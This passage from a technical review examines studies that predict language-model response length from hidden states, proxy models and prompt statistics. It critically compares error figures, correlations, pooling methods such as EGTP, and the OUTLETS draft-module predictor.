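| Llama-3.1-8B | ShareGPT | 355.9 (276.7) | 84.9 | 132.8 | 135.2 | 283.3 |
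| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 250.3 (206.9) | 46.8 | 102.9 | 112.8 | 285.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LMSYS | 257.6 (299.0) | 92.4 | 126.7 | 144.3 | 178.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ShareGPT | 1,053.9 (536.8) | 210.8 | 262.2 | 255.2 | 936.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alpaca | 725.9 (374.2) | 189.0 | 200.0 | 201.8 | 656.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LMSYS | 791.7 (536.1) | 189.1 | 224.4 | 229.4 | 800.0 |

The hidden-state predictor has the lowest error in every row. Its error is 5 to 19 percent below that of the better proxy for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap is 27 to 55 percent, which is harder to explain. The two Llama models' response lengths on Alpaca have similar means and standard deviations, yet BERT's error rises from 70.0 tokens for the smaller model to 102.9 for the larger one, while the hidden-state predictor's falls from 56.9 to 46.8. The larger model's lengths may be harder to infer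 from the text, or the proxies may have trained badly. Wen and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results don't show how much the errors vary between training runs.

OPT represents the small language models that Fu and colleagues and others use. Wen and colleagues measured the errors in its length estimates, so those errors don't show how well a model trained to rank would order the same requests.

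The prompted estimates are worse than a constant guess in at least five of the nine rows. Always guessing the mean length gives an average absolute error no larger than the standard deviation, and the prompted estimates exceed the standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B on ShareGPT and Alpaca and for Qwen on all three datasets. In two of these rows, their error is larger than the mean length, so always guessing zero tokens would have been more accurate. Qwen can write out long reasoning before its answer, and its estimates may have covered only the answer. Wen and colleagues did not train the models to estimate length, so their results don't apply to the estimates from Zheng and colleagues' trained models.

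### Simple statistics of the prompt

Much simpler predictors can also do better than a constant. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to the grade-school problems in GSM8K, predicting the length of Llama-3.1-8B's responses from two kinds of surface feature. One was the prompt's length in tokens, characters and words. The other was its vocabulary, measured by TF-IDF, which gives each word a weight. In its basic form, the weight is

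(times the word appears in the prompt) × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word).

A word that appears in every training prompt has a weight of zero, while one that appears in 75 of the 7,473 prompts has a weight of about 4.6 per appearance. The regression used up to 5,000 words and ignored their order.

| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
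| Prompt length only | 52.4 |
| TF-IDF only | 52.0 |
| Both | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the prompt-end state | 42.3 |

The surface features together lower the error by 8.2 tokens, half of the probe's improvement over the constant. The two kinds of feature largely duplicate each other, since they lower the error by 6.3 and 6.7 tokens when used separately. This makes sense for word problems, where a longer text tends to contain more quantities and need more steps. The regression achieves 34 percent of the improvement that the sampling spread allows, compared with the probe's 69 percent.

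The probe's remaining advantage of 8.2 tokens may overstate how much information hidden states add beyond the text. A regression on word counts treats "three times as many" and "as many as three times" identically. A fine-tuned BERT model can distinguish them, so it might close some of the gap. Some advantage would probably remain, because the proxies in the comparison by Wen and colleagues did worse than hidden states in every row.

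Merzouk and colleagues ran this check for only one model on one dataset. For their other combinations, they compare the probe with a constant, so part of its improvement over the constant may also come from surface features. Their counting prompts are an extreme case, because a short script could predict the length almost exactly from the number in the prompt, while the probe on Llama's hidden states is off by about 30 tokens.

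## Total length decoded from the end of the prompt

Before the model produces its first token, the remaining length and the total length are equal. Wen and colleagues call prediction at this point static, as opposed to dynamic prediction, which updates the estimate as the response grows. Most of the evidence that static prediction from hidden states is possible comes from two studies. Dong and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on chat prompts and reported correlations, while Merzouk and colleagues trained linear probes on seven datasets and reported prediction errors in tokens.

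### Correlations on chat prompts

Dong and colleagues start from a general definition. For a prompt x and the model's response y, they choose a rule g that turns the response into a label. For length, g(y) is the number of tokens in y. They then train a probe to predict the label from H_x, the hidden state at the end of the prompt in one of the layers:

probe(H_x) ≈ g(y).

If the predictions are clearly better than trivial ones, they conclude that the model exhibits "response planning". They also require that the label can't be inferred from the next token alone. Their example is a model that must answer yes or no in the language of the question. A probe could predict "oui" or "non" rather than "yes" or "no" just by detecting French, which gives little information about what the model will write later.

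This definition is easy to meet. The prompt-end state contains information about the prompt, so anything a reader could guess from the prompt's text can also count as planned. If some prompts ask for an essay and others for a single date, a probe could predict length well from a state that records only the kind of request. "Planning" in this sense means that an attribute is predictable from the state, which doesn't imply that the model has chosen a length.

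For the length experiments, Dong and colleagues used base and chat-tuned versions of four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B). They trained the probes on UltraChat prompts and tested transfer on a second set they call AlpacaEval, although their link leads to the Alpaca instructions. They excluded incomplete responses and those with more than 1,000 or fewer than 8 tokens. For each model, they tried 11 probe sizes on every layer, or 352 combinations for a model with 32 layers, and reported the best combination's test score, averaged over three training runs.

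| Model | Version | UltraChat: Pearson | UltraChat: Kendall | AlpacaEval: Pearson | AlpacaEval: Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | tuned | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | tuned | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | tuned | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | tuned | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2-7B | base | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | base | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
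| Mistral-7B | base | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | base | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Kendall's coefficient K is the easiest to interpret because, ignoring ties, a predictor puts a fraction (1 + K)/2 of all pairs in the right order. The tuned Qwen2-7B results correspond to 83 percent of pairs on UltraChat and 73 percent on AlpacaEval. The base Llama-2-7B result on AlpacaEval corresponds to about 58 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

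The AlpacaEval scores only partly support Dong and colleagues' claim that the probes detect general patterns and not peculiarities of one dataset. For every tuned model, the Pearson coefficient fell by at least 0.25 from UltraChat to AlpacaEval prompts, so a good deal of what the probes had learned applied only to UltraChat. Because correlation ignores scale, the scores also don't show whether the predicted lengths were accurate in tokens.

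They also conclude that models need fine-tuning to develop a strong representation of structural attributes such as length. The gap between tuned and base models is large, but it has other possible explanations. The base models saw worked examples before each question, which may have made their responses more alike. Plots of predicted and actual lengths extend to only 400 or 500 tokens for the base models, compared with 800 to 1,000 for the tuned ones. A narrower range of lengths lowers the correlation even if the errors in tokens stay the same. When the probes predicted the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K solutions, a coarse measure of length, the gap nearly disappeared for two of the models. Spearman's coefficient was 0.84 for the base Qwen2-7B and 0.82 for the tuned one, and 0.65 for the base Mistral-7B and 0.67 for the tuned one. The gap remained clearer for the Llama models, with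 the tuned versions ahead.

The length scores are harder to interpret because Dong and colleagues created extra examples by cutting responses off at random points before the end. They paired the hidden state at each cut with a label, presumably the number of tokens still to come. They kept each original response and its shortened versions in the same split, so the test sets also contain shortened responses. The correlations therefore probably mix predictions of total length from the prompt with predictions of remaining length from partway through a response. Scores for the prompt-end state alone may be higher or lower.

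For length and the number of steps, scores stopped improving at about 16 intermediate units, and the largest probes sometimes overfitted. Dong and colleagues conclude that the information is easy to extract, although even a probe with 16 units on a state of 4,096 numbers has about 65,600 weights. Scores were low in the early layers, highest in the middle ones and somewhat lower in the last.

The same study is a source for the claim that a model's planning weakens in the middle of a response and recovers towards the end. Dong and colleagues observed this pattern when they predicted which animal would appear in a story and whether the model would answer a medical question correctly, but they did not test for it when predicting length.

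### Errors in tokens on seven datasets

Merzouk and colleagues train their Completion Length Probe only at the last position of the prompt, which avoids mixing positions. The probe is linear, takes the hidden states of all layers joined together as input, and is trained to predict the length of one sampled response.

They tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, on seven datasets. Five contain ordinary questions: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and OpenThoughts, which appeared above, MATH (competition problems) and TriviaQA (factual questions). The other two, Count and Countdown, contain prompts to write out numbers in order. The next table gives the probe's average error, the error of always guessing the median and, in brackets, the ratio of the first to the second.

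| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.3 / 58.7 (0.72) | 80.5 / 116.2 (0.69) | 74.9 / 84.8 (0.88) |
| MATH | 115.3 / 166.3 (0.69) | 132.1 / 194.1 (0.68) | 132.3 / 174.7 (0.76) |
| MMLU-Pro | 117.2 / 204.2 (0.57) | 134.9 / 204.8 (0.66) | 131.5 / 196.2 (0.67) |
| OpenThoughts | 141.7 / 212.2 (0.67) | 199.1 / 272.6 (0.73) | 165.4 / 195.8 (0.84) |
| TriviaQA | 44.2 / 57.9 (0.76) | 110.8 / 160.6 (0.69) | – |
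| Count | 29.7 / 150.2 (0.20) | 31.2 / 147.7 (0.21) | 135.1 / 263.2 (0.51) |
| Countdown | 5.3 / 150.2 (0.04) | 8.4 / 150.6 (0.06) | 35.9 / 265.1 (0.14) |

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, for example, the ratio of 0.72 means the probe's error is 28 percent lower than the constant guess's.

Comparing models by their errors in tokens alone would be misleading. On GSM8K, Olmo's responses vary much more in length than Llama's. The probe's error is nearly twice as large for Olmo as for Llama, and larger even than the error of a constant guess for Llama. But relative to a constant guess for the same model, the probe does slightly better on Olmo.

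The probe beats the constant guess in all 20 combinations, which is strong evidence that prompt-end states contain linearly readable information about length. On ordinary questions, the probe's error is between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of the constant guess. Merzouk and colleagues describe this range as "roughly half to three-quarters" of the baseline, but four of the 14 ratios are above three-quarters. Some of the remaining error comes from random variation in length between responses sampled from the same prompt, which no probe on this state could remove. For Llama on GSM8K, a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieves half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

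The figures for OpenThoughts are less certain than those for the other datasets. Merzouk and colleagues set aside 800 problems for training and 200 for testing. After they dropped the responses that reached the cap, Llama had roughly 500 to 550 responses left for training and 125 to 138 for testing. The probe has more than enough weights to memorise that many examples, so its success on new problems is evidence that it did more than memorise. But a ratio based on about 130 responses could change noticeably with a different selection of problems. They trained each probe three times and found differences of less than one token, but retraining doesn't measure how much the results depend on which problems were selected.

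### Counting tasks

In the Count task, the prompt asks the model to count from 0 to n, where n is between 0 and 300, and to output only the numbers, separated by spaces. Countdown asks for the same numbers in reverse. If every number and every space takes one token, the response has n + 1 numbers, n spaces and an end-of-sequence token:

T = (n + 1) + n + 1 = 2n + 2.

If the model always followed the instruction, lengths would be spread evenly from 2 to 602 tokens, and a constant guess would miss by 150.5 tokens on average. The actual figure for Llama is 150.2, so it apparently almost always follows the instruction.

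Merzouk and colleagues argue that a probe that does well on these tasks must be reading relevant information from the hidden states, not relying on regularities in the dataset. But that information could simply be the number in the prompt. Because T = 2n + 2, a linear probe that recovers n can also give the length if its output is doubled and increased by two. A linear probe's accuracy on these prompts therefore cannot show whether the hidden states represent the number or the length. Changing the step size would distinguish the two. Counting from 0 to 300 in fives takes 61 numbers instead of 301, so a probe that reads only the final number would predict a response about five times too long.

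The difference between the two tasks also suggests that the probe reads the number n. Llama's error is 29.7 tokens on Count but only 5.3 on Countdown, even though the responses are equally long. In Countdown, the first number the model writes is n itself, and it computes its first token from the prompt-end state, so that state must contain n in a readable form. In Count, the first token is 0 whatever n is. Countdown therefore contains the kind of first-token shortcut that Dong and colleagues designed their prompts to prevent. Mistral's error of 35.9 tokens on Countdown is consistent with this explanation, because its tokenizer splits numbers into digits and the first token of a countdown from 257 is only the 2. But the probe also does much worse for Mistral on Count, so the separate digits may cause other difficulties.

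Each evaluation prompt also appears in training, with the same prompt-end state, because both sets contain one response for every n from 0 to 300. A probe could therefore do well by memorising 301 states and their lengths. The ordinary datasets provide better evidence, despite their smaller improvements, because their evaluation prompts are separate from the training prompts.

### Comparing correlations with errors

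A Pearson coefficient of 0.85 seems much more impressive than an error of 0.72 times the baseline. A rough conversion makes the two comparable. If predicted and actual lengths jointly follow a bell curve, and the predictions have the best possible scale, then a Pearson coefficient r corresponds to

error relative to a constant guess = √(1 − r²).

| Pearson coefficient | Error relative to a constant guess |
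|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

By this conversion, the error in Dong and colleagues' best chat result is 53 percent of the error from guessing the same length every time. Converted the other way, Merzouk and colleagues' ratios on ordinary questions correspond to coefficients between about 0.47 and 0.82, with 0.69 for Llama on GSM8K. These figures are approximate because real lengths have longer tails than a bell curve, but the two studies' results are closer than they first appear.

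A high correlation can go together with large errors. If a constant guess misses by 200 tokens, a probe with a correlation coefficient of 0.85 still misses by about 105. A server could use such predictions to run requests with shorter responses first, since it would order most pairs correctly. But it could not safely reserve only enough memory for the predicted length, because about half of the responses would be longer.

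The correlation also depends on how varied the prompts are. Suppose a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 100 tokens on two datasets and are unrelated to its predictions. The correlation is 0.87 if response lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, as on the first dataset, but 0.55 if they have a standard deviation of 120, as on the second, although the probe is equally accurate in tokens. General chat requests therefore tend to produce higher correlations than a set of similar maths problems.

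Variation in difficulty has a similar effect in Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied models that write out long reasoning before giving an answer, and predicted the number of reasoning tokens, leaving out the answer. Their linear probe reads the state of one layer at the marker that opens the reasoning. It minimises

squared error + α × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|),

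where the second term, known as a lasso penalty, pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. On MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual reasoning length was 0.84 for a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. That corresponds to an error of about 0.54 times that of a constant guess.

MATH divides its problems into five levels of difficulty, and the models reason for longer on harder problems. Sheng and colleagues found that the average hidden state moves in almost the same direction for each step up in difficulty, by a distance roughly proportional to the extra reasoning. A probe that detected only difficulty would therefore also predict length fairly well, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two the probe detects. But the predictor gave higher estimates for everyday questions altered to provoke needless reasoning than for the originals. This suggests that it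 can rank some prompts outside mathematics, but it doesn't show how accurate the estimates are.

The two main studies also used different decoding methods. Merzouk and colleagues sampled responses, so lengths vary even for the same prompt, which limits their probe's accuracy. Dong and colleagues trained and tested their probes on greedy responses, which avoids this limit. They suggest extending their method to sampling by either averaging an attribute over perhaps ten responses or training the probe to predict the whole distribution. Wang and colleagues later did something close to both with the ProD method.

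Dong and colleagues used a nonlinear probe on the best single layer, while Merzouk and colleagues used a linear probe on all layers together. Their models, prompts, decoding methods and scores also differed, so the two studies don't show whether a nonlinear probe predicts length better than a linear one. The linear results do show that a linear probe can recover a useful part of the information.

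### Model size

Dong and colleagues also compared ten tuned models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on UltraChat prompts, using the best layer and probe size for each. Within each of the four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5), larger models gave higher rank correlations for length, but a larger model from one family could score below a smaller one from another. The researchers left out base models because the small ones had too little room for worked examples and the large ones didn't follow the instructions.

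They interpret the trend as evidence that larger models plan better. But larger models also have wider hidden states, which give the probe more inputs, and more layers for the search to choose from. Their response lengths may also vary more, which would raise the correlation without making the predictions more accurate in tokens. Comparing each model's error with that of its own constant baseline would rule out this last explanation.

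Sheng and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 across models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so reasoning length on maths problems is fairly predictable even for small reasoning models. They tested mainly Qwen models, so the result may not hold for reasoning models from other families.

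## Which hidden states predict length best

A model computes thousands of hidden states for a typical prompt, and a length predictor has to reduce them to a single estimate. Most of the predictors described so far read only the states at the last position of the prompt, though from different layers. Others pool the states, combining those from every position into one vector.

The hidden state of the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt through attention, but it need not contain everything relevant to length, because the model can attend to earlier tokens again as it writes. Pooling states across the prompt could recover what the last one lacks. However, a token's state cannot reflect any text that comes after it. If a long document ends with "answer in one word", only the states from that instruction onwards can reflect it, and averaging them with thousands of earlier states would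 dilute that information.

### Pooling the prompt's hidden states

For a prompt of n tokens with states h_1 to h_n in some layer, the usual options are:

- last token: h = h_n
- average: h = (h_1 + … + h_n) / n
- maximum: each component of h is the largest value of that component among h_1, …, h_n
- weighted average: h = w_1·h_1 + … + w_n·h_n, with weights that add up to one

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, use a weighted average. Their method, EGTP (Entropy-Guided Token Pooling), gives more weight to positions where the model is less certain about the next token. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities P_i,

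H_i = −(sum over all tokens v of P_i(v) × log P_i(v)),

and turns the entropies into weights with a softmax:

w_i = e^(H_i) / (e^(H_1) + … + e^(H_n)).

If the model gives k tokens equal probability and all others none, the entropy H_i is log k, so e^(H_i) is k. Suppose the three positions in a prompt have 16, 3 and 1 equally likely next tokens, and each hidden state has two components.

| Position | Equally likely next tokens | Weight | Hidden state |
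|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16/20 = 0.80 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 | (0, 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1/20 = 0.05 | (1, 1) |

EGTP produces the vector (1.65, 0.65), which is close to the first state. The last token gives (1, 1), the average (1, 1.67) and the maximum (2, 4).

Because the weights grow exponentially with entropy, a few positions can get most of the weight in a long prompt. If one position out of 1,000 had 10,000 equally likely next tokens and every other position had five, that one position would get two-thirds of the weight. Positions near the start are likely to get large weights, since the model has little context there.

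To justify using entropy, Xie and colleagues trained a BERT model with a linear output to predict length on 10,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured a token's importance by how strongly small changes in its hidden state affect the squared error. Importance and entropy had a correlation of 0.45, so entropy accounts for about a fifth of the variation in importance. This is limited support for the method, because BERT did not generate the responses and, unlike the models whose states EGTP is meant to use, it processes text in both directions.

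### Choosing the training target

A predictor can output either a length directly or a probability for each of several length ranges, called bins. With ordinary bins, training rewards only the probability that the predictor gives to the correct bin, so it penalizes a miss by one bin as much as a miss by ten.

EGTP uses soft labels to avoid this. If the true length falls in bin i, the target probability for bin j is proportional to e^(−|j−i|), so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each bin further away. With five bins of 100 tokens each, a response of 250 tokens gets these labels:

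| Bin | 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The estimate is the mean of the predicted distribution, calculated by multiplying each bin's centre by its probability and adding the results. In this example, a predictor that matched the soft label exactly would output 250 tokens. But for a response of 50 tokens, the label can spread probability only to longer bins, so an exact match would give about 105 tokens. Soft labels alone therefore raise estimates for the shortest responses and lower them for the longest.

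A second term in the training loss counteracts this bias:

loss = λ × (cross-entropy between predicted and soft labels) + (1 − λ) × (squared error of the estimate).

On LMSYS-Chat-1M, training with squared error alone (λ = 0) gave an average error of 82 to 84 tokens, compared with about 70 for cross-entropy alone (λ = 1) and about 68 for λ = 0.99. Xie and colleagues note that the squared error is typically about a hundred times as large as the cross-entropy. That would explain why 0.99 works best, since the two terms then contribute about equally. At 0.95, the value in their main experiments, squared error would still contribute about five times as much as cross-entropy.

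The other common target is the logarithm of the length, which Wen and colleagues define as z = log(1 + length). Predicting 100 tokens for a 200-token response then gives almost the same loss as predicting 1,000 for a 2,000-token response.

Xie and colleagues compared these targets on responses from Qwen2.5-7B. Their closest equivalent to ordinary bins was label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct bin and spreads it evenly over all the others.

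| Target | Long prompts | Reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels with squared error | 83.7 | 139.1 | 92.8 |
| Log length | 135.7 | 136.1 | 208.0 |
| Bins with label smoothing | 158.4 | 144.9 | 268.9 |

Predicting log length gave a lower average error than predicting smoothed bins on all three kinds of data. Wen and colleagues also found that predicting a length directly was consistently better than choosing a bin. Both results suggest that a method using bins needs to account for how far apart they are. Only Xie and colleagues compared EGTP's soft labels with log length, and the soft labels were far better on two kinds of data and about equal on the third.

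### EGTP's results on ForeLen

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark called ForeLen because earlier test sets contained few long responses and little complex reasoning. It has 23,556 prompts in three groups. The long-prompt group has 1,100 prompts from LongBench and ZeroSCROLLS, two collections of tasks about long documents. The reasoning group has 550 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions.

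The remaining 93 percent are mathematics, science and coding problems for reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues recorded the responses while training models with GRPO, a method that samples several responses to each prompt (four in this case) and reinforces the better ones. Each model changes during training, so the recorded lengths come from different versions of it.

They tested four ways of pooling on Qwen2.5-7B, with these average errors in tokens:

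| Pooling | Reasoning | Long prompts | Reinforcement learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-weighted (EGTP) | 133.6 | 81.6 | 95.2 | 103.5 |
| Maximum | 137.9 | 122.7 | 98.5 | 119.7 |
| Last token | 139.1 | 135.4 | 105.4 | 126.6 |
| Average | 142.4 | 173.9 | 149.9 | 155.4 |

EGTP's error is on average 18 percent lower than the last token's. The gap is 40 percent on long prompts, 10 percent on reinforcement learning and 4 percent on reasoning. The average weights the three groups equally, although the long-prompt group has only 220 test prompts. That group accounts for more than three-quarters of EGTP's overall advantage.

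Xie and colleagues also compared EGTP with TRAIL, a 2025 predictor by Shahout and colleagues. TRAIL applies a small network to the language model's hidden states and can update its estimate as the response grows. EGTP's average error was lower than TRAIL's by 24 and 25 percent for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and by 31 and 36 percent for Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. But TRAIL did better on reasoning for both Qwen models, which contradicts Xie and colleagues' claim that EGTP beats every other method in every scenario.

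Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, Xie and colleagues report EGTP errors of 115.0 tokens on LongBench and 93.4 on ZeroSCROLLS, but an error of 81.6 for the two together, which is lower than either and so cannot come from the same run. Replacing 81.6 with the average of the two separate figures would raise EGTP's overall error from 103.5 to 111.0 tokens and shrink its lead over TRAIL from 25 to 20 percent. The comparison also lacks a baseline that always predicts the median length, so the results don't show how much of the variation in length any of the methods captured.

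The choice of layer seems to matter less. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, the average error fell from 85.9 tokens for layer 1 to 70.3 for layer 12, then rose slightly to 73.9 for layer 24, the last. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern. EGTP nevertheless uses the final layer for simplicity, although its error in this test was about 5 percent higher than layer 12's.

### Conflicting evidence on pooling

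Wang and colleagues retested EGTP and TRAIL alongside the ProD methods described earlier and got the opposite result. One of their versions of TRAIL uses the last token's final-layer state, and the other uses the average final-layer state over all prompt tokens. The table gives average errors against the median length of 16 responses.

| Model and scenario | Constant median | TRAIL, last token | TRAIL, average | EGTP |
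|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Math | 59.6 | 35.1 | 44.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen, Coding | 56.4 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 57.1 |
| Qwen, LongSequence | 146.1 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen, Chat | 264.9 | 127.5 | 143.5 | 276.3 |
| Qwen, mean of the four | 131.8 | 64.2 | 76.2 | 113.2 |
| Llama, Math | 32.1 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| Llama, Coding | 37.8 | 35.7 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama, LongSequence | 95.7 | 41.0 | 51.0 | 46.7 |
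| Llama, Chat | 213.3 | 95.0 | 116.8 | 148.1 |
| Llama, mean of the four | 94.7 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 65.3 |

The last token beats EGTP in all eight cases. In three of them, EGTP does slightly worse than always guessing the median. About three-quarters of the gap between the two Qwen averages comes from Chat, but the last token still leads substantially on the other three scenarios. The two studies do agree that entropy weighting beats a plain average on long prompts.

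The training labels don't explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using one sampled response per prompt for both training and testing, and EGTP still trailed the last token in all eight cases. The layer doesn't explain it either, because both studies used the final one. A lack of tuning doesn't explain it, since Wang and colleagues tried 50 combinations of bin count and λ for EGTP. Their search stopped at λ = 0.95, below the best value Xie and colleagues found, but that value reduced the error by only a few tokens compared with cross-entropy alone.

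Part of the conflict may come from a difference in what the two studies call TRAIL. Xie and colleagues describe their version as reading "Llama's internal embeddings", even when it predicts the lengths of Qwen's responses. They also report that it runs an external model and uses about 268 megabytes of memory, nearly the same as a DistilBERT predictor and far too little for any of the Llama models in their tests. These details suggest that their TRAIL didn't read the served model's hidden states. If it didn't, EGTP's lead over it would mostly reflect the advantage of those states over a separate small model, and would be little evidence about pooling.

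That does not explain the last-token result in Xie and colleagues' own pooling test. Wang and colleagues found that EGTP's weights tend to concentrate on a few early tokens, which may not reflect the rest of the prompt. This could be especially harmful in their setup, which puts the same system prompt before every request in a scenario. The hidden states of those opening tokens are identical each time because they cannot depend on the request that follows. If most of the weight falls on them, the pooled vector hardly varies between requests, and the predictor can do little better than output a constant. That would fit the Chat result for Qwen, where a plain average of the states roughly halved the error.

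This problem could go unnoticed in ForeLen's reinforcement-learning group, which mixes six datasets with different system prompts and typical response lengths. A vector dominated by the system prompt would still reveal which dataset a request came from. This doesn't explain EGTP's large advantage on long prompts, though, because the two datasets in the long-prompt group share a system prompt.

The amount of data may also matter. On LongBench with Qwen2.5-7B, Xie and colleagues used 330 training prompts and 110 test prompts, and reported errors of 115.0 tokens for EGTP and 150.5 for TRAIL. Wang and colleagues used 3,789 training prompts and 961 test prompts, and reported errors of 69.8 tokens for EGTP and 57.7 for last-token TRAIL. Scoring against medians lowers all of Wang and colleagues' errors, but with single responses they still found 96.8 for EGTP and 88.1 for TRAIL. Xie and colleagues'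 results could change noticeably with a different selection of 110 test prompts.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues is stronger because it has larger test sets for long prompts, a constant baseline and, in the version with single responses, eight repetitions. However, they wrote their own implementation of EGTP, and they were proposing a method that also uses the last token. The last token is the safer default until someone tests all the pooling methods on the same ForeLen states, with a constant baseline.

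### Predicting length from another model's states

EGTP also had the lowest errors for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, at 87.3 and 68.3 tokens. The dataset contains both models' responses, but the models' hidden states are not public, so EGTP cannot have used them. Xie and colleagues don't say in the main text or the appendix which model's hidden states they used instead.

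Whichever model it was, EGTP used its hidden states on the prompts to predict another model's response lengths, so EGTP is a proxy predictor in these two tests. Its success shows that the text of a prompt carries information about the length of GPT-4's response, and that this information is easy to extract from another model's states. It is not evidence that GPT-4 itself represents the length of its response.

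Xie and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states already contain enough information to determine the length of its response. But if one model's states can predict another's lengths, a good prediction from an open model's own states may also reflect only what the prompt says. A direct test would compare predictions of one model's response lengths from its own states and from another model's, using the same prompts, layer and training method. The early attempt by Zheng and colleagues with Vicuna, GPT-2 and LLaMA came close to this test, but two of its three predictors seem to have failed to train.

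A model's own hidden states may improve predictions of its response length. Compared with S3, the DistilBERT predictor, EGTP had 38 percent lower error for Qwen2.5-7B, whose states were available, but only 9 percent lower error for GPT-4. The tests also used different prompts, so the gap may have other causes.

Another test used WritingPrompts, a dataset of story prompts whose longest text exceeds 17,000 tokens. EGTP's error was 195.9 tokens, compared with 211.0 for S3, whose results varied by 28 tokens between runs. Xie and colleagues suggest that EGTP captures patterns related to how models end their responses. But people on Reddit wrote the stories in this dataset, so if the labels are the lengths of those stories, the test provides no evidence about how models end their responses.

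For a serving engineer, one of EGTP's main attractions is that it takes only about 0.7 milliseconds per prediction when the served model has already computed the hidden states. With a closed model, the engineer loses this advantage because they have to run a second model on every prompt to get the states, as with any other proxy.

### Reading the draft module

Wen and colleagues read hidden states from a different place. Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft module proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel. The server keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first one the large model rejects. If the module proposes four tokens and the large model accepts the first three, the acceptance rate for that round is 3/4. Checking several tokens together can take little longer than generating one, so a good draft module saves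 time.

The OUTLETS predictor builds on EAGLE-3, a system whose draft module takes the large model's hidden states as input. For each position, OUTLETS concatenates the states from layer 2, the middle layer and the layer two below the top, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix to get a shorter vector. A small transformer decoder processes these vectors. Its attention can learn which positions in the prompt to draw on, whereas EGTP sets the weights with a formula.

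The decoder's output goes to two heads. The draft head turns it into probabilities for the next token. The length head is a small nonlinear network that outputs an estimate of log(1 + length). During training, the large model stays fixed, and the draft module and both heads learn together by minimising

loss = L_draft + 0.1 × L_length + 0.00001 × (sum of the squared weights in the length head).

L_draft is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the draft head's probabilities are from the large model's. L_length is the squared error in log length. The last term discourages large weights to reduce overfitting.

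Wen and colleagues argue that a draft module should be a good source of information about length because it is trained to look ahead, while the large model's states mainly serve to produce the next token. The next table compares predictions made before the response starts by OUTLETS and by their ordinary hidden-state predictor, whose results appeared above. The last column is for a network with the same design as OUTLETS, trained only to predict length.

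| Model | Prompts | Ordinary predictor | OUTLETS | Same design, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | ShareGPT | 109.5 | 100.1 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Alpaca | 56.9 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | LMSYS | 73.6 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ShareGPT | 84.9 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 46.8 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LMSYS | 92.4 | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ShareGPT | 210.8 | 186.7 | 195.0 |
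| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alpaca | 189.0 | 172.1 | 172.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LMSYS | 189.1 | 166.8 | 164.9 |

OUTLETS has a lower error than the ordinary predictor in all nine rows, by 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on LMSYS and by 2 to 12 percent in the other eight.

The last column makes it less likely that looking ahead explains the improvement. A network of the same design that never learned to draft tokens is within 5 percent of OUTLETS in every row and beats it in two. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the design, which has attention across positions and far more capacity, rather than from training in speculative decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the draft module has 72.3 million parameters, slightly more than DistilBERT, while the length head has 2.6 million. Drafting may still help a little, since OUTLETS is more accurate in five rows and ties in two, but these small differences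 are uncertain because they come from a single random seed.

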